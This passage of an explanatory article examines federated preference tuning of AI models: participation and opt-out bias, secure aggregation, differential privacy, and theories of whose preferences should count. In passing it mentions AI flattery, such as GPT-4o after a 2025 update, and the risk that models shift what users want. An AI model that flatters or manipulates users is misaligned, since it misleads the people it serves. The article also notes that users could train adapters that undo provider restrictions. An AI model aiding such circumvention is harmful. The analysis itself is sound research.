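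| What happened to the available phones | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never received a training task | 20.5 million | 58% |
| Received a task but never finished one | 6.5 million | 18% |
| Contributed to the model | 8.5 million | 24% |

The server was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular times, so the 24 per cent were not a random sample. In the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them, with no bias in how often each phone took part. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no eligible data.

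So far, Google has trained models with up to 10 million parameters this way. The smallest language models in the preference experiments had about 80 million, and most had at least half a billion. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environments.

### Which phones qualify

The system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe lets a phone train a model only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, to protect the owner's battery and data allowance. The phone also needs a recent version of Android and at least 2 gigabytes of memory. They acknowledge that most people in some countries rarely have access to an unmetered network.

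Memory requirements would exclude more people if their phones had to train a language model. A model with half a billion parameters takes up 1 gigabyte at two bytes per parameter, before counting the memory needed for training.

Availability also varies over the day. In a mostly American group of users, four times as many phones took part at the busiest time as at the quietest. The server invited 30 per cent more phones than it needed, because 6 to 10 per cent dropped out and others were too slow.

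Such conditions can bring in people a model was not meant for. Google's model for search suggestions was intended for users in the United States and Canada, but many phones in and around India also joined the training because their default setting is American English. These phones were most active during the North American daytime, when few American phones were charging. Yang and colleagues found that the model's average error rose during those hours. They add that phones charging by day may be older ones with weak batteries, so location may not explain the whole difference.

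#### How much unequal participation matters

*Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) simulated training using one week of records of when 136,000 phones were charging, idle and on Wi-Fi. By the time the model converged, more than 30 per cent of phones had never taken part, and the most active 30 per cent had done 81 per cent of the computation. Accuracy was 3.1 per cent lower on average, and up to 9.2 per cent lower, than in a simulation where every phone was always available.

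The simulation may understate the harm to particular users because the researchers assigned the availability records to clients at random. Phones that rarely took part held much the same kind of data as the others. In reality, someone who seldom has Wi-Fi may also write differently or want different answers.

*Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 50,000 phones in a European capital and found that owners of newer, more expensive and faster phones travelled further and less predictably. The researchers sorted the phones into three tiers by age, price and speed, and trained a model to predict a person's next location. Selecting phones evenly from the three tiers improved their measure of fairness by up to 34 per cent without reducing accuracy.

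Fairness can therefore change while average accuracy stays the same, which weakens one of Google's safeguards. Bonawitz and colleagues relied on live tests before release to detect whether biased participation had made a model worse, and reported that they had not yet found this problem. A test that measures only average performance could miss a loss confined to owners of cheap phones.

### People who opt out

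Apple's system uses only phones whose owners have opted in to data collection, while Gboard's users can opt out. Paulik and colleagues acknowledge that relying on volunteers may introduce bias. People who dislike a model's answers may also be less willing to help train it.

Suppose that 70 of 100 users prefer warm replies and 30 prefer blunt ones. If half of those who prefer blunt replies opt out because the model is too warm for them, 70 of the remaining 85 users, or 82 per cent, prefer warmth. The next model will be warmer still, and more of the users who prefer blunt replies may leave.

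Goetze, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *FLOSS*, prove that adding more phones does not generally remove this kind of bias. They correct for it by estimating how likely each kind of user is to take part, then selecting the remaining users in inverse proportion to that likelihood. In the example, 15 users who prefer blunt replies remain, and the server would select each of them twice as often as each of the others, which restores the 70/30 split.

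The server needs to know how satisfied users are, so FLOSS asks them. The method assumes that a user's data and opinions affect the decision to opt out only through the user's satisfaction. In simulations with many clients, it came close to the accuracy of training without any opt-outs, but Goetze and colleagues have not yet tested it on real users. It also cannot represent a group in which nobody takes part. Selecting the same people more often weakens their privacy guarantee, because their data is used more often.

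### How the server protects one person's contribution

#### Secure aggregation

In secure aggregation, each pair of phones shares a secret random number. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the server sums the updates.

For example, phones A, B and C have updates of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 9.

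| Phone | Update | Random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +7 +4 | 11.5 |
| B | −0.2 | −7 +9 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.3 | −4 −9 | −12.7 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The server can compute that the sum is 0.6 but not what any phone contributed. Bonawitz and colleagues describe a protocol with four rounds of messages. The phones set up their secrets in the first two rounds and upload their masked updates in the third. In the fourth, the remaining phones reveal the secrets needed to unmask the sum, which works even if some phones have dropped out, as long as enough remain.

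In secure aggregation, the server's work grows with the square of the number of phones, which limited each group to hundreds of phones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported on more than twenty models, only two of which used secure aggregation.

#### Differential privacy

Even a correct sum can reveal something about one person, and a trained model can memorise unusual text. Differential privacy limits both risks. In Gboard's older system, each round worked as follows:

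1. Each phone trains the model on its own data and calculates the change in the parameters, Δ.
2. The phone clips the change to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖Δ‖). If C is 5 and the change has length 10, this halves every number in it.
3. The server adds up the clipped changes.
4. It adds random noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation of z times C, and divides by the number of phones.

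Xu and colleagues used z = 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round. The noise on each parameter was therefore seven times as large as the biggest change any one phone could make, but small compared with the combined effect of thousands of phones. The server added this noise to the running total of all rounds, which gives a formal privacy guarantee even when the server can't select phones uniformly at random.

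These steps also change how much each client counts. The clipped updates are weighted equally, whereas ordinary federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that heavy users of an app may dominate its training. Clipping limits their influence, as does a timer that made Gboard's phones wait one to six days before taking part again, but someone with two phones can still contribute twice.

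The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on how many people share a model. Gboard's next-word model for Portugal had about 0.8 million users and a privacy loss of 1.86 on the scale that Xu and colleagues use, where lower is better. Brazil's had 16.6 million users and a privacy loss of 0.45. Individual phones took part more often in Portugal's smaller population, up to eight times compared with three in Brazil.

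### The cost to people with unusual data

Clipping can also move the model towards the majority. In the one-parameter reward model from earlier, where 70 per cent of clients prefer reply A, training settles at the true 70/30 split only because each client who prefers B contributes a gradient of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for each client who prefers A.

If clients take one step per round and the server clips their gradients to 0.3, those who prefer B lose more than half of their influence, while the others lose none. The model then settles at an 87 per cent preference for A instead of 70 per cent. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, that shift raises the policy's odds of giving reply A from about 4,800 to 1 to about 200 million to 1, before any noise is added.

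Xu and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps adjusting C towards the median update length, although Gboard's released models used a fixed C. In this example, the median always comes from the majority. Both groups' updates would therefore have the same length after clipping, so the majority would outweigh the minority in every round and the predicted probability would keep rising towards 100 per cent. The effect could be weaker in a large network, where the two groups' updates would not be exact opposites.

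#### Evidence from experiments

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) used images of handwritten digits to test how much differential privacy reduces accuracy for small groups. In differential privacy, the parameter ε limits how much one person's or one image's data can change the probability of any result, and a lower ε means stronger privacy. The training data had 6,000 images of most digits but fewer of 8. With only 50 images of 8, the model could not learn to recognise it when ε was below 10.

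Xu and colleagues report values of ε between about 5 and 10 for the models that rank Gboard's suggestions while someone types. The digit experiment used values in the same range, but Gboard's privacy guarantee covers all the training data on a phone instead of a single image, and each Gboard model draws on a population of about 0.8 to 6.6 million phones. The digit experiment therefore can't be used to predict how much accuracy a small group of Gboard users loses.

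The gap between groups does not always grow as privacy gets stronger. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that with enough noise, the model guesses at random for everyone, which makes the groups equal without helping any of them. It also found that lowering the clipping threshold delays the harm from noise, because the noise shrinks with the threshold. But this also cuts more from large updates, which often come from minorities, so it can help or hurt them.

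#### Proposed remedies

Researchers have proposed several changes to clipping:

- *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) adjusts each group's contribution to make up for what it loses to clipping. This requires knowing which group the data belong to.
- *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for an adaptive threshold, and this improved accuracy for the worst-served class. In the example with two groups, a minimum of 0.3 would stop the rise at 87 per cent.
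- *SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth one.

An image classifier can learn the digit 8 without forgetting the other digits. But when clients give opposite labels to the same replies, any correction that helps the minority makes a shared model worse for the majority.

### Checking whose preferences moved the model

If a server receives only the sum of clients' updates, its operator cannot tell whose preferences moved the model. Suppose the updates of 100 clients add up to +40. 70 clients could have pushed up by 1 and 30 down by 1, or 40 could have pushed up by 1 while the other 60 had no preference. In the first case, the model is moving against the wishes of 30 people.

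Several of the methods tested in experiments rely on information that secure aggregation is designed to hide. FedBiscuit's server needs information about which selector fits each client, and APPA's server needs each group's scores. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that it can be hard to detect poor experiences for some groups while maintaining privacy.

#### Private statistics

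One solution is to measure each group separately. Each phone could test the model on its owner's past choices and report the result along with the owner's group, such as an age range or region. The server would receive only noisy totals.

Apple has used this approach to check for bias by looking for differences between demographic groups when people added state identity cards to their iPhones, according to Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data*. Apple is a member of Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. Users had to opt in, and Apple limited storage of the data to 90 days. The experts Partnership on AI consulted said that privacy protection was not enough, because a company also has to decide what fairness means and provide staff and money to act on the results.

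Such a check works least well for the groups that most need it. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 people changes the measured accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points for a group of 100,000, but by about 10 points for a group of 500, which is enough to hide a serious problem. People who refuse to help train the model may also refuse to take part in the check.

*Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Google uses private statistics to find words on users' phones that Gboard's vocabulary lacks. Similar statistics on the requests an assistant handles badly could point to needs its developers had overlooked.

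#### Audits inside protected servers

The protected environments that Gboard now uses can run any approved program on the encrypted data, so a program could also calculate accuracy for every region and release only noisy results. The public log would let outsiders check what the program measures.

The log may not show how Google selects or transforms the data. Daly and colleagues allow a developer to keep the processing of each user's data secret, as long as it does not affect the privacy guarantee. An outsider could confirm that the model protects privacy without knowing, for example, whether a hidden step removes certain kinds of text.

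*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends monitoring participation and dropout after release. This is easier than measuring preferences, because the server only has to count the phones that qualified, started and finished, for each region or type of phone.

### What the operator still decides

Users supply the data in these systems, but the company that runs the server makes many of the decisions that shape the model.

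| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Gboard's language models first learn from public web pages |
| Who shares a model | Google trains separate models by language and country |
| What users can react to | A centrally trained model chose Gboard's search suggestions, and the federated model could only hide them |
| What counts as approval | Apple counted a tap on a headline in one test and time spent reading in another |
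| How much each phone counts | Google sets the clipping threshold, the noise and the waiting time |
| When to stop and release | Google compares models in live tests of typing speed and corrections |

How Apple defined approval may have affected its results. When a tap counted as a positive label, people opened more articles but did not spend significantly more time in the app. When Apple counted only articles that people had read for a minimum time, both articles opened and time spent rose. Apple also tuned more settings in the second test, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

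The choice of when to stop training can favour one use over another. Gboard's Spanish model for Spain predicted the next word about as well after 1,240 rounds as it did after 1,900, when training ended. Google kept training because another feature, which suggests longer phrases, was still improving.

An operator that federated the preference tuning of an assistant would have to make the same decisions. It would also choose many of the prompts and replies that users compare, and could set safety limits that users' labels cannot change. Whether it should be allowed to set such limits is a normative question, but they also have a practical purpose, because malicious clients can shift a shared model.

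## Arguments about whose preferences ought to count

An operator who sets client weights and safety limits is making moral choices, and measuring the training cannot show whether those choices are right. As Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, people can be mistaken in what they choose and believe, so an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from their choices. Someone still has to decide whose choices to use and whether to exclude those of sociopaths, for example. Gabriel thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than the one true moral theory.

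There is a mathematical argument for averaging, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out in order to criticise it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered people whose preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility and who agree about the facts. If an AI system obeys the same axioms, and prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

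U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + w_nU_n(x).

Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial chooser should imagine having the same chance of being anyone.

The objective of federated averaging, Σ p_m F_m, resembles Harsanyi's sum, but it adds up errors in predicting labels instead of benefits to people, so the college chatbot in the earlier example could fit most users' labels and still lower the average benefit. Adding up scores returned by clients comes closer to Harsanyi's sum, provided a given score represents the same benefit for everyone.

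Gabriel adds that reward-maximising training methods suit theories about the greatest total good better than theories of rights. A right protects a person even when overriding it would increase the total good. Giving a minority more weight does not provide this protection, because enough clients on the other side can still outweigh the minority.

### Three senses of pluralism

"Serving people who disagree" can mean several things. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

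- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers faithfully from whichever permitted perspective someone selects.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

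Suppose 60 per cent of a population wants to legalise cannabis. An Overton-pluralistic model asked about legalisation would explain both positions. A steerable model could answer as a libertarian or a religious conservative. A distributional model would support legalisation in 60 per cent of its answers.

Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a broad definition makes weak views look as credible as strong ones. Steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels such as "conservative" invite stereotypes. Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose a reference population, and the model then repeats harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them. The three approaches can also conflict, since a view held by 5 per cent of people might appear in every Overton answer but in only one in twenty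 distributional answers.

The federated designs differ in which of these they could deliver. Most of the possibilities in the table are inferred from how the designs work and were not tested in the experiments described earlier.

| Design | Range of reasonable answers | Steering to a chosen view | Matching a population's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared policy (FedDPO, FedBis) | If users prefer such answers | Through the prompt | With a suitable β and starting model |
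| Several shared selectors (FedBiscuit) | If the policy combines the selectors' favourites | With a separate policy for each selector | If the server samples selectors by cluster size |
| Scores returned to the server (APPA) | With a rule that picks several replies | Through the prompt | Roughly, for survey forecasts |
| Personal models | For users who want it | Towards the user's own view | Across all users, but not in one user's answers |

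FedBiscuit's majority vote discards what the minority's selector has learned, but the server doesn't have to use a majority vote. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that choose several winners, which a model could merge into one answer. This would work for opinions about cannabis but not for tone, because a reply can't be both warm and blunt.

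An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, presented several perspectives by combining a base model with models of particular communities, but it needed another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives itself.

Ordinary preference tuning seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with people's before and after tuning, using a distance that is 0 for a perfect match. For Gemma-7B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Nearly all the other comparisons went the same way, although the study covered only a few older models and two sets of questions. The loss would distort a simulated opinion poll, but it may not matter for a customer-service assistant, which probably shouldn't vary its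 answers at random.

### Who has a claim to a say

#### One person, one vote

Equal votes follow from a principle that voting theorists call anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same if two voters swap ballots. In federated training, this means giving each person equal weight, however many labels or devices they have. Equal voting has democratic appeal, and Conitzer and colleagues point to evidence that voting by diverse groups can also improve answers to factual questions.

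A server that counts people needs a way to verify that they are real. Suppose 520 of 1,000 users prefer reply A and 480 prefer B. Someone with 41 fake accounts could give B the majority. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) therefore calls for robust verification in democratic alignment. But checking identities could take away some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, unless the check proves that each client is a different person without revealing who.

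Equal votes can also produce unjust results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a group of annotators, most of whom do not notice antisemitic tropes. A model trained on their equally weighted judgements of harm will let such tropes through. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) likewise argues that majorities have often supported discrimination in the past, and proposes a fixed set of minimum principles that no vote can weaken. A defender of equal votes can accept such principles and let users vote on everything else, in which case the disagreement is about who writes the principles.

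#### Weight by use

The usual weights in federated averaging give more influence to people who use a model more. One could defend this by saying that they are also affected by more of its answers. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, offers the more general principle that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are.

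How much someone uses a model is a poor measure of how strong their preferences are. Someone who asks one question about a cancer diagnosis may have more at stake than someone who asks for 500 limericks. Weighting by use also gives no influence to people who cannot afford the service. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, warn that when private companies provide the models, their customers set the agenda.

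As a compromise, a server could give each extra label from the same user less weight. In the earlier example, a user with 500 preference pairs outweighed nine users with 10 each. Weighting by the square root of the number of pairs would cut the heavy user's share from 85 to 44 per cent, so the other nine together would outweigh that user.

Broome's principle could also support a lottery. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be less fair than varying it. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer A and the rest prefer B. If the model always gives A, the majority always get the reply they prefer and the minority never do. If it gives A 70 per cent of the time and B otherwise, users in the majority get their preferred reply 70 per cent of the time and those in the minority 30 per cent, but the average across all users falls from 70 to 58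 per cent. This might be acceptable for jokes, but hardly for medical advice.

#### Priority to the worst-served group

APPA and MaxMin-RLHF prioritize groups that the model serves badly. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that justice requires paying particular attention to how some uses of AI affect the worst-off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the people most exposed to a harm tend to know most about it. A developer might therefore choose them to judge what is harmful, even if they are few.

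A rule that maximises the lowest score can favour a group that is not badly off in any other way. If wealthy investors give the lowest scores because the model won't help them evade tax, the rule will favour tax evasion. Sorensen and colleagues note that majority rule, by contrast, can oppress minorities, and that adding up utilities can give fanatics too much influence.

One reply is to give priority only to complaints that other people could not reasonably reject, a test associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. The investors' complaint would fail this test. But a server that receives only scores cannot apply it, because a victim of discrimination and a frustrated tax evader could both give a score of 0.2.

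#### People who are affected but do not use the model

Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system affects, including children and animals, for whom someone else would have to speak, whereas federated learning draws on the people who own a suitable device and use the product. A man who asks for a message that will pressure his former partner into meeting him may be delighted with the reply, but the woman who receives it never gets to label it.

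Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy such a model, and a system that averages their preferences would supply the stories. Giving the copyright holders a veto would protect them even if none of them are users.

If everyone affected had a veto, though, one refusal could block almost anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could follow rules that people *would* agree to in a fair negotiation, and that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on a common scale for everyone's preferences. Where a use hardly affects others, people who disagree can have separate systems. But somebody still has to guess what people would agree to, and a developer may guess in its own favour.

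A more practical option is to ask some of the people affected. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing representative samples like those used for citizens' assemblies, electing representatives, or letting people delegate their say. A federated server could add such a panel as extra clients with a fixed share of the weight, though the size of that share would be another moral choice.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) understand alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that the goal of making a model "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. They also argue that this goal, like that of following the user's intentions, neglects the need for justification.

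### Choosing a voting rule openly

Knowing who has a vote does not settle the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, which ordinary reward learning approximates, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting first eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A rule called ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. One majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The rule drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, so B comes first.

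Three reasonable voting rules can pick three different winners from the same votes. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that a rule for ranking three or more options must let one person dictate the result if it always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a rule for combining preferences deliberately. They propose adding a step to RLHF in which a jury ranks the replies and a stated rule combines the rankings, before any reward model learns from them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise argues that training already applies a voting rule through its loss function, and that since disagreement will not go away, developers should choose on principle how to combine conflicting preferences. This is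 easiest in the scores-only designs, where the rule is already explicit.

The choice of rule also affects whether people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose two people rate a reply 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The average is 5. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to what that person wants. The median is 6 either way, so the third person gains nothing by exaggerating. But under the median, a minority's ratings can have no effect on the result. Basic secure aggregation also gives the server only a sum, from which it cannot calculate a median.

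Critics accept that voting rules differ but doubt that a better one would make the result legitimate. *Align AI to Our Aspirations* points out that the annotation budget often determines whose preferences a developer collects, so the "aggregate preference" may not represent any real public. It adds that a fair process can produce bad norms, and that written principles are easier to challenge than norms hidden in a reward model. Conitzer and colleagues could agree with much of this, since they treat choosing the participants as part of the problem and allow people to vote on principles as well as replies.

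### Separate community models with shared limits

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that society could have several AI systems, just as friends who cannot agree on a restaurant can split up. They also warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for everybody, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict.

An informal proposal for federated fine-tuning tries to combine separate models with common limits. Its author was concerned about people misusing AI, and about AI persuading well-meaning people to do harm. Social feedback keeps most people roughly in line with their culture, and the proposal would give AI models something similar. It has three parts:

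1. Feedback from all users continually makes small changes to some of a model's weights. Users' devices send anonymous gradients to the provider.
2. Different communities train separate models, so that no single group decides the norms for everyone.
3. Feedback from all of humanity also reaches every community's model, to keep it within limits that other cultures can tolerate.

One community's model might then strongly endorse a religious observance while still reflecting that most people do not share it. The author hopes the shared feedback would make it hard for any model to endorse terrorism or genocide, but presents this as an untested idea.

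The proposal gives no formula. The simplest would be to minimise F_c + λF, where F_c is the average loss on the community's labels, F is the average loss on everyone's, and λ is the weight given to the shared feedback. If a share s of the community and a share q of humanity favour a reply, the best-fitting probability that it is preferred is (s + λq)/(1 + λ). When this falls below one half, the model ranks the reply below the alternative, even if most of the community favours it.

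| View | Support in the community | Support worldwide | λ above which the model rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual religious custom | 80% | 10% | 0.75 |
| Violent extremism | 100% | 1% | 1.02 |

In this example, any λ large enough to restrain the extremists also makes the religious community's model contradict the community's own custom. Restraining the extremists takes a larger λ because they all agree with one another. Making each update small would not help, since many small updates in the same direction eventually have the same effect as a few large ones.

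Asking people what they would tolerate, rather than what they want for themselves, might help. Most people do not want to follow another religion's customs but are willing to let others do so. If the shared feedback recorded this tolerance, support for such a custom might rise to 90 per cent while support for terrorism stayed near zero. Collecting this feedback would require more than ordinary preference pairs.

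#### The author's own objection

The author worries most about the huge risk that federated fine-tuning for alignment would treat popularity as truth. Mobs have not judged right and wrong much better than dictators, and a rule that nobody objects to may be too weak to be useful. A model that continually learns from everyone's approval could also penalise people for holding unusual beliefs, including correct ones.

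The suggested remedy is to train how the model handles disagreement without training the content of beliefs. Developers would first reward the model for pointing out contested claims, acknowledging opposing views and presenting those views in their strongest form. Collective feedback would then penalise it only for failing to do these things.

One proposal is that a model should be able to reason from a user's premise without reopening the debate each time, even if most people reject the premise. If 90 per cent of people think that eating meat is fine and a user has concluded that it is wrong, a phrase such as "given the premise" would usually be enough to mark the assumption. The model would say more when an unusual assumption supports a conclusion that many people would find objectionable.

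This remedy resembles Overton pluralism and shares its weakness, because someone has to decide which claims are contested. Flags could also reintroduce the pressure to conform. If the model attaches them mainly to uncommon assumptions, a vegetarian will see more of them than a meat-eater, even though each disagrees equally with the other. Users would also have to label replies by how fairly they handle disagreement. If they instead reward replies they agree with, the training will still steer beliefs.

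### Personal models within limits

Personalisation takes the division into communities to its limit by giving each user their own model. Kirk and colleagues argue that companies already personalise their models, but to the wrong people, the crowdworkers who supply feedback. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Five contractors supplied half of the feedback for one OpenAI model, and about 20 workers supplied four fifths of it for one Anthropic model. Explicitly personal models could let users choose the tone and values they want, and could work better for people whose dialect, disability or culture the crowdworkers did not share.

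#### Echo chambers and flattery

People often like to hear that they are right. In a shared model, labels from users who disagree partly offset one another, but a personal adapter learns from only one person's labels. Users can also rate only the replies they see, so once a model stops offering opposing arguments, its user cannot reward a good one. Kirk and colleagues fear that these effects would add up across society, leaving people in separate information bubbles with less and less in common.

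Their evidence comes largely from social media and recommender systems, and they describe much of their account as informed speculation. Shared models can also flatter users, as GPT-4o did after an update in 2025. Some users want a model that challenges them, and personalisation could give them one. A long trial that randomly assigned people to personal or shared models could measure whether personalisation narrows their views.

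#### Who sets the limits

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules, in which no lower tier can override a higher one:

| Tier | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed restrictions | Law, applied by the model's provider | No terrorist content |
| 2. Optional rules | The provider, or a company building on the model | Present several views on contested topics |
| 3. Personal requirements | The user | Be sarcastic |

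In a federated system, the first two tiers would apply to the shared model and the third to the user's adapter. This separation may fail if both run on a device the user controls, because the user could train an adapter that undoes the provider's restrictions, and private training would make this hard to detect. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar problem with openly available models, which anyone with enough skill and computing power can modify.

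Basing the first tier on law also assumes that the law is just. A government could require every provider to suppress criticism of it, and users could not override the rule. *Align AI to Our Aspirations* would therefore put its moral floor above some laws. If a law required a model to state a falsehood, no answer could satisfy both the law and the floor. If the law required only silence, the model could interpret it narrowly, refuse to answer, or disclose that it had left something out.

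Kirk and colleagues leave open which principles should decide the content of each tier. The public could help write these principles. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* cites Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment as evidence that principles written by the public can be at least as legitimate as those written by developers. People would still disagree about the limits, but those whose views did not prevail would have taken part in the debate.

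### Whether preferences are the right target

The goal of all these positions is to satisfy people's preferences fairly, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are only evidence of what matters. Preferences can rest on false information, adapt to oppressive circumstances or conflict with the person's own values. Gabriel likewise distinguishes a person's preferences from their instructions, intentions, interests and values. A smoker may at the same time ask for help finding cigarettes, want to smoke, have an interest in stopping and value self-control.

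Paid annotators usually judge replies against a standard, such as which one follows the instructions better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the resulting labels teach a model what a good assistant does, even though researchers call them preferences. A user on a phone is more likely to pick the reply they enjoy. Replacing annotators with users could therefore make the data more representative but also move it further from any standard of good assistance.

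Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others. It would still learn the user's tastes, but as a separate task. A federated system could follow this division by training the shared model on judgements about good assistance and each adapter on personal taste.

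Letting a developer look past people's preferences to their "real" values risks paternalism, because the developer can attribute whatever values it likes to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues limit this risk by leaving the norms to public negotiation and by having the assistant respect the user's autonomy. They also accept ordinary preference learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another.

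*Justice After Identity* (2026) also treats preferences as evidence, and argues that alignment needs a procedure for distinguishing legitimate differences from preventable harm. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that even pluralistic methods treat preferences as static.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. A system that only satisfies preferences therefore cannot distinguish respecting users from changing what they want. Continual federated training would be especially prone to this problem. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer warm replies, the model becomes warmer, and after a year 85 per cent prefer them. The labels would show a better fit between model and users, whether the users had discovered something they liked or had just got used to it. Friends, teachers and books also change what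 people want, so a change alone doesn't prove manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

### Values cards instead of preference pairs

In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, Edelman and Klingefjord propose collecting values directly. A participant reads a contentious request to a chatbot, then discusses with a second chatbot what a wise reply should take into account. The second chatbot writes the result on a "values card", which the participant can correct until it seems right. If a participant offers an ideological goal such as white supremacy, the second chatbot looks for a motive that others could share, such as protecting one's community.

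Participants then see other people's cards and choose the wisest ones for that request. They also judge whether another card is more comprehensive than their own, meaning a model that followed it would not need to consider theirs separately. These judgements link the cards into a "moral graph". A reward model would learn to recognise replies that apply the wisest relevant values, and the language model would train on its scores.

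A setting called h controls how far the system follows these links. Suppose 60 people vote for card a, 30 for b and 10 for c. Everyone who chose a considers b more comprehensive, and everyone who chose b says the same of c. If h counts the number of links that each vote may follow, the results are:

| h | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
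| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With h = 2, a value that only 10 people proposed wins every vote. This could let a minority's insight spread when averaging would prevent it. Edelman and Klingefjord give the example of a doctor who is unusually good at talking to patients, whose approach others might recognise as wiser than their own. But people who voted for a never said they preferred c, and may disagree with b's supporters about c. Edelman and Klingefjord accept that there may be a trade-off between wisdom and legitimacy.

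*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) reports that participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and felt clearer about what mattered to them. This is encouraging, but people might also endorse a flattering description that a chatbot had suggested. Edelman and Klingefjord acknowledge this risk and say the process may also favour English speakers, educated people and those who find introspection easy. One reader objected that large public processes have not reliably produced wisdom and would rather give the task to wise elders, though someone would still have to choose the elders.

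The method isn't meant for conflicts that one side must lose. Edelman and Klingefjord expect such conflicts to show up as loops, in which two groups each rank their own card above the other's. The system would then discard the related votes and leave the dispute to some other process, so the model would still need a rule from elsewhere for the hardest disagreements between users.

Federating the method would also be awkward, because other participants have to read a card to judge it, so its text cannot stay on the device. A short statement of what someone cares about most may be more sensitive than a thousand choices between warm and blunt replies.
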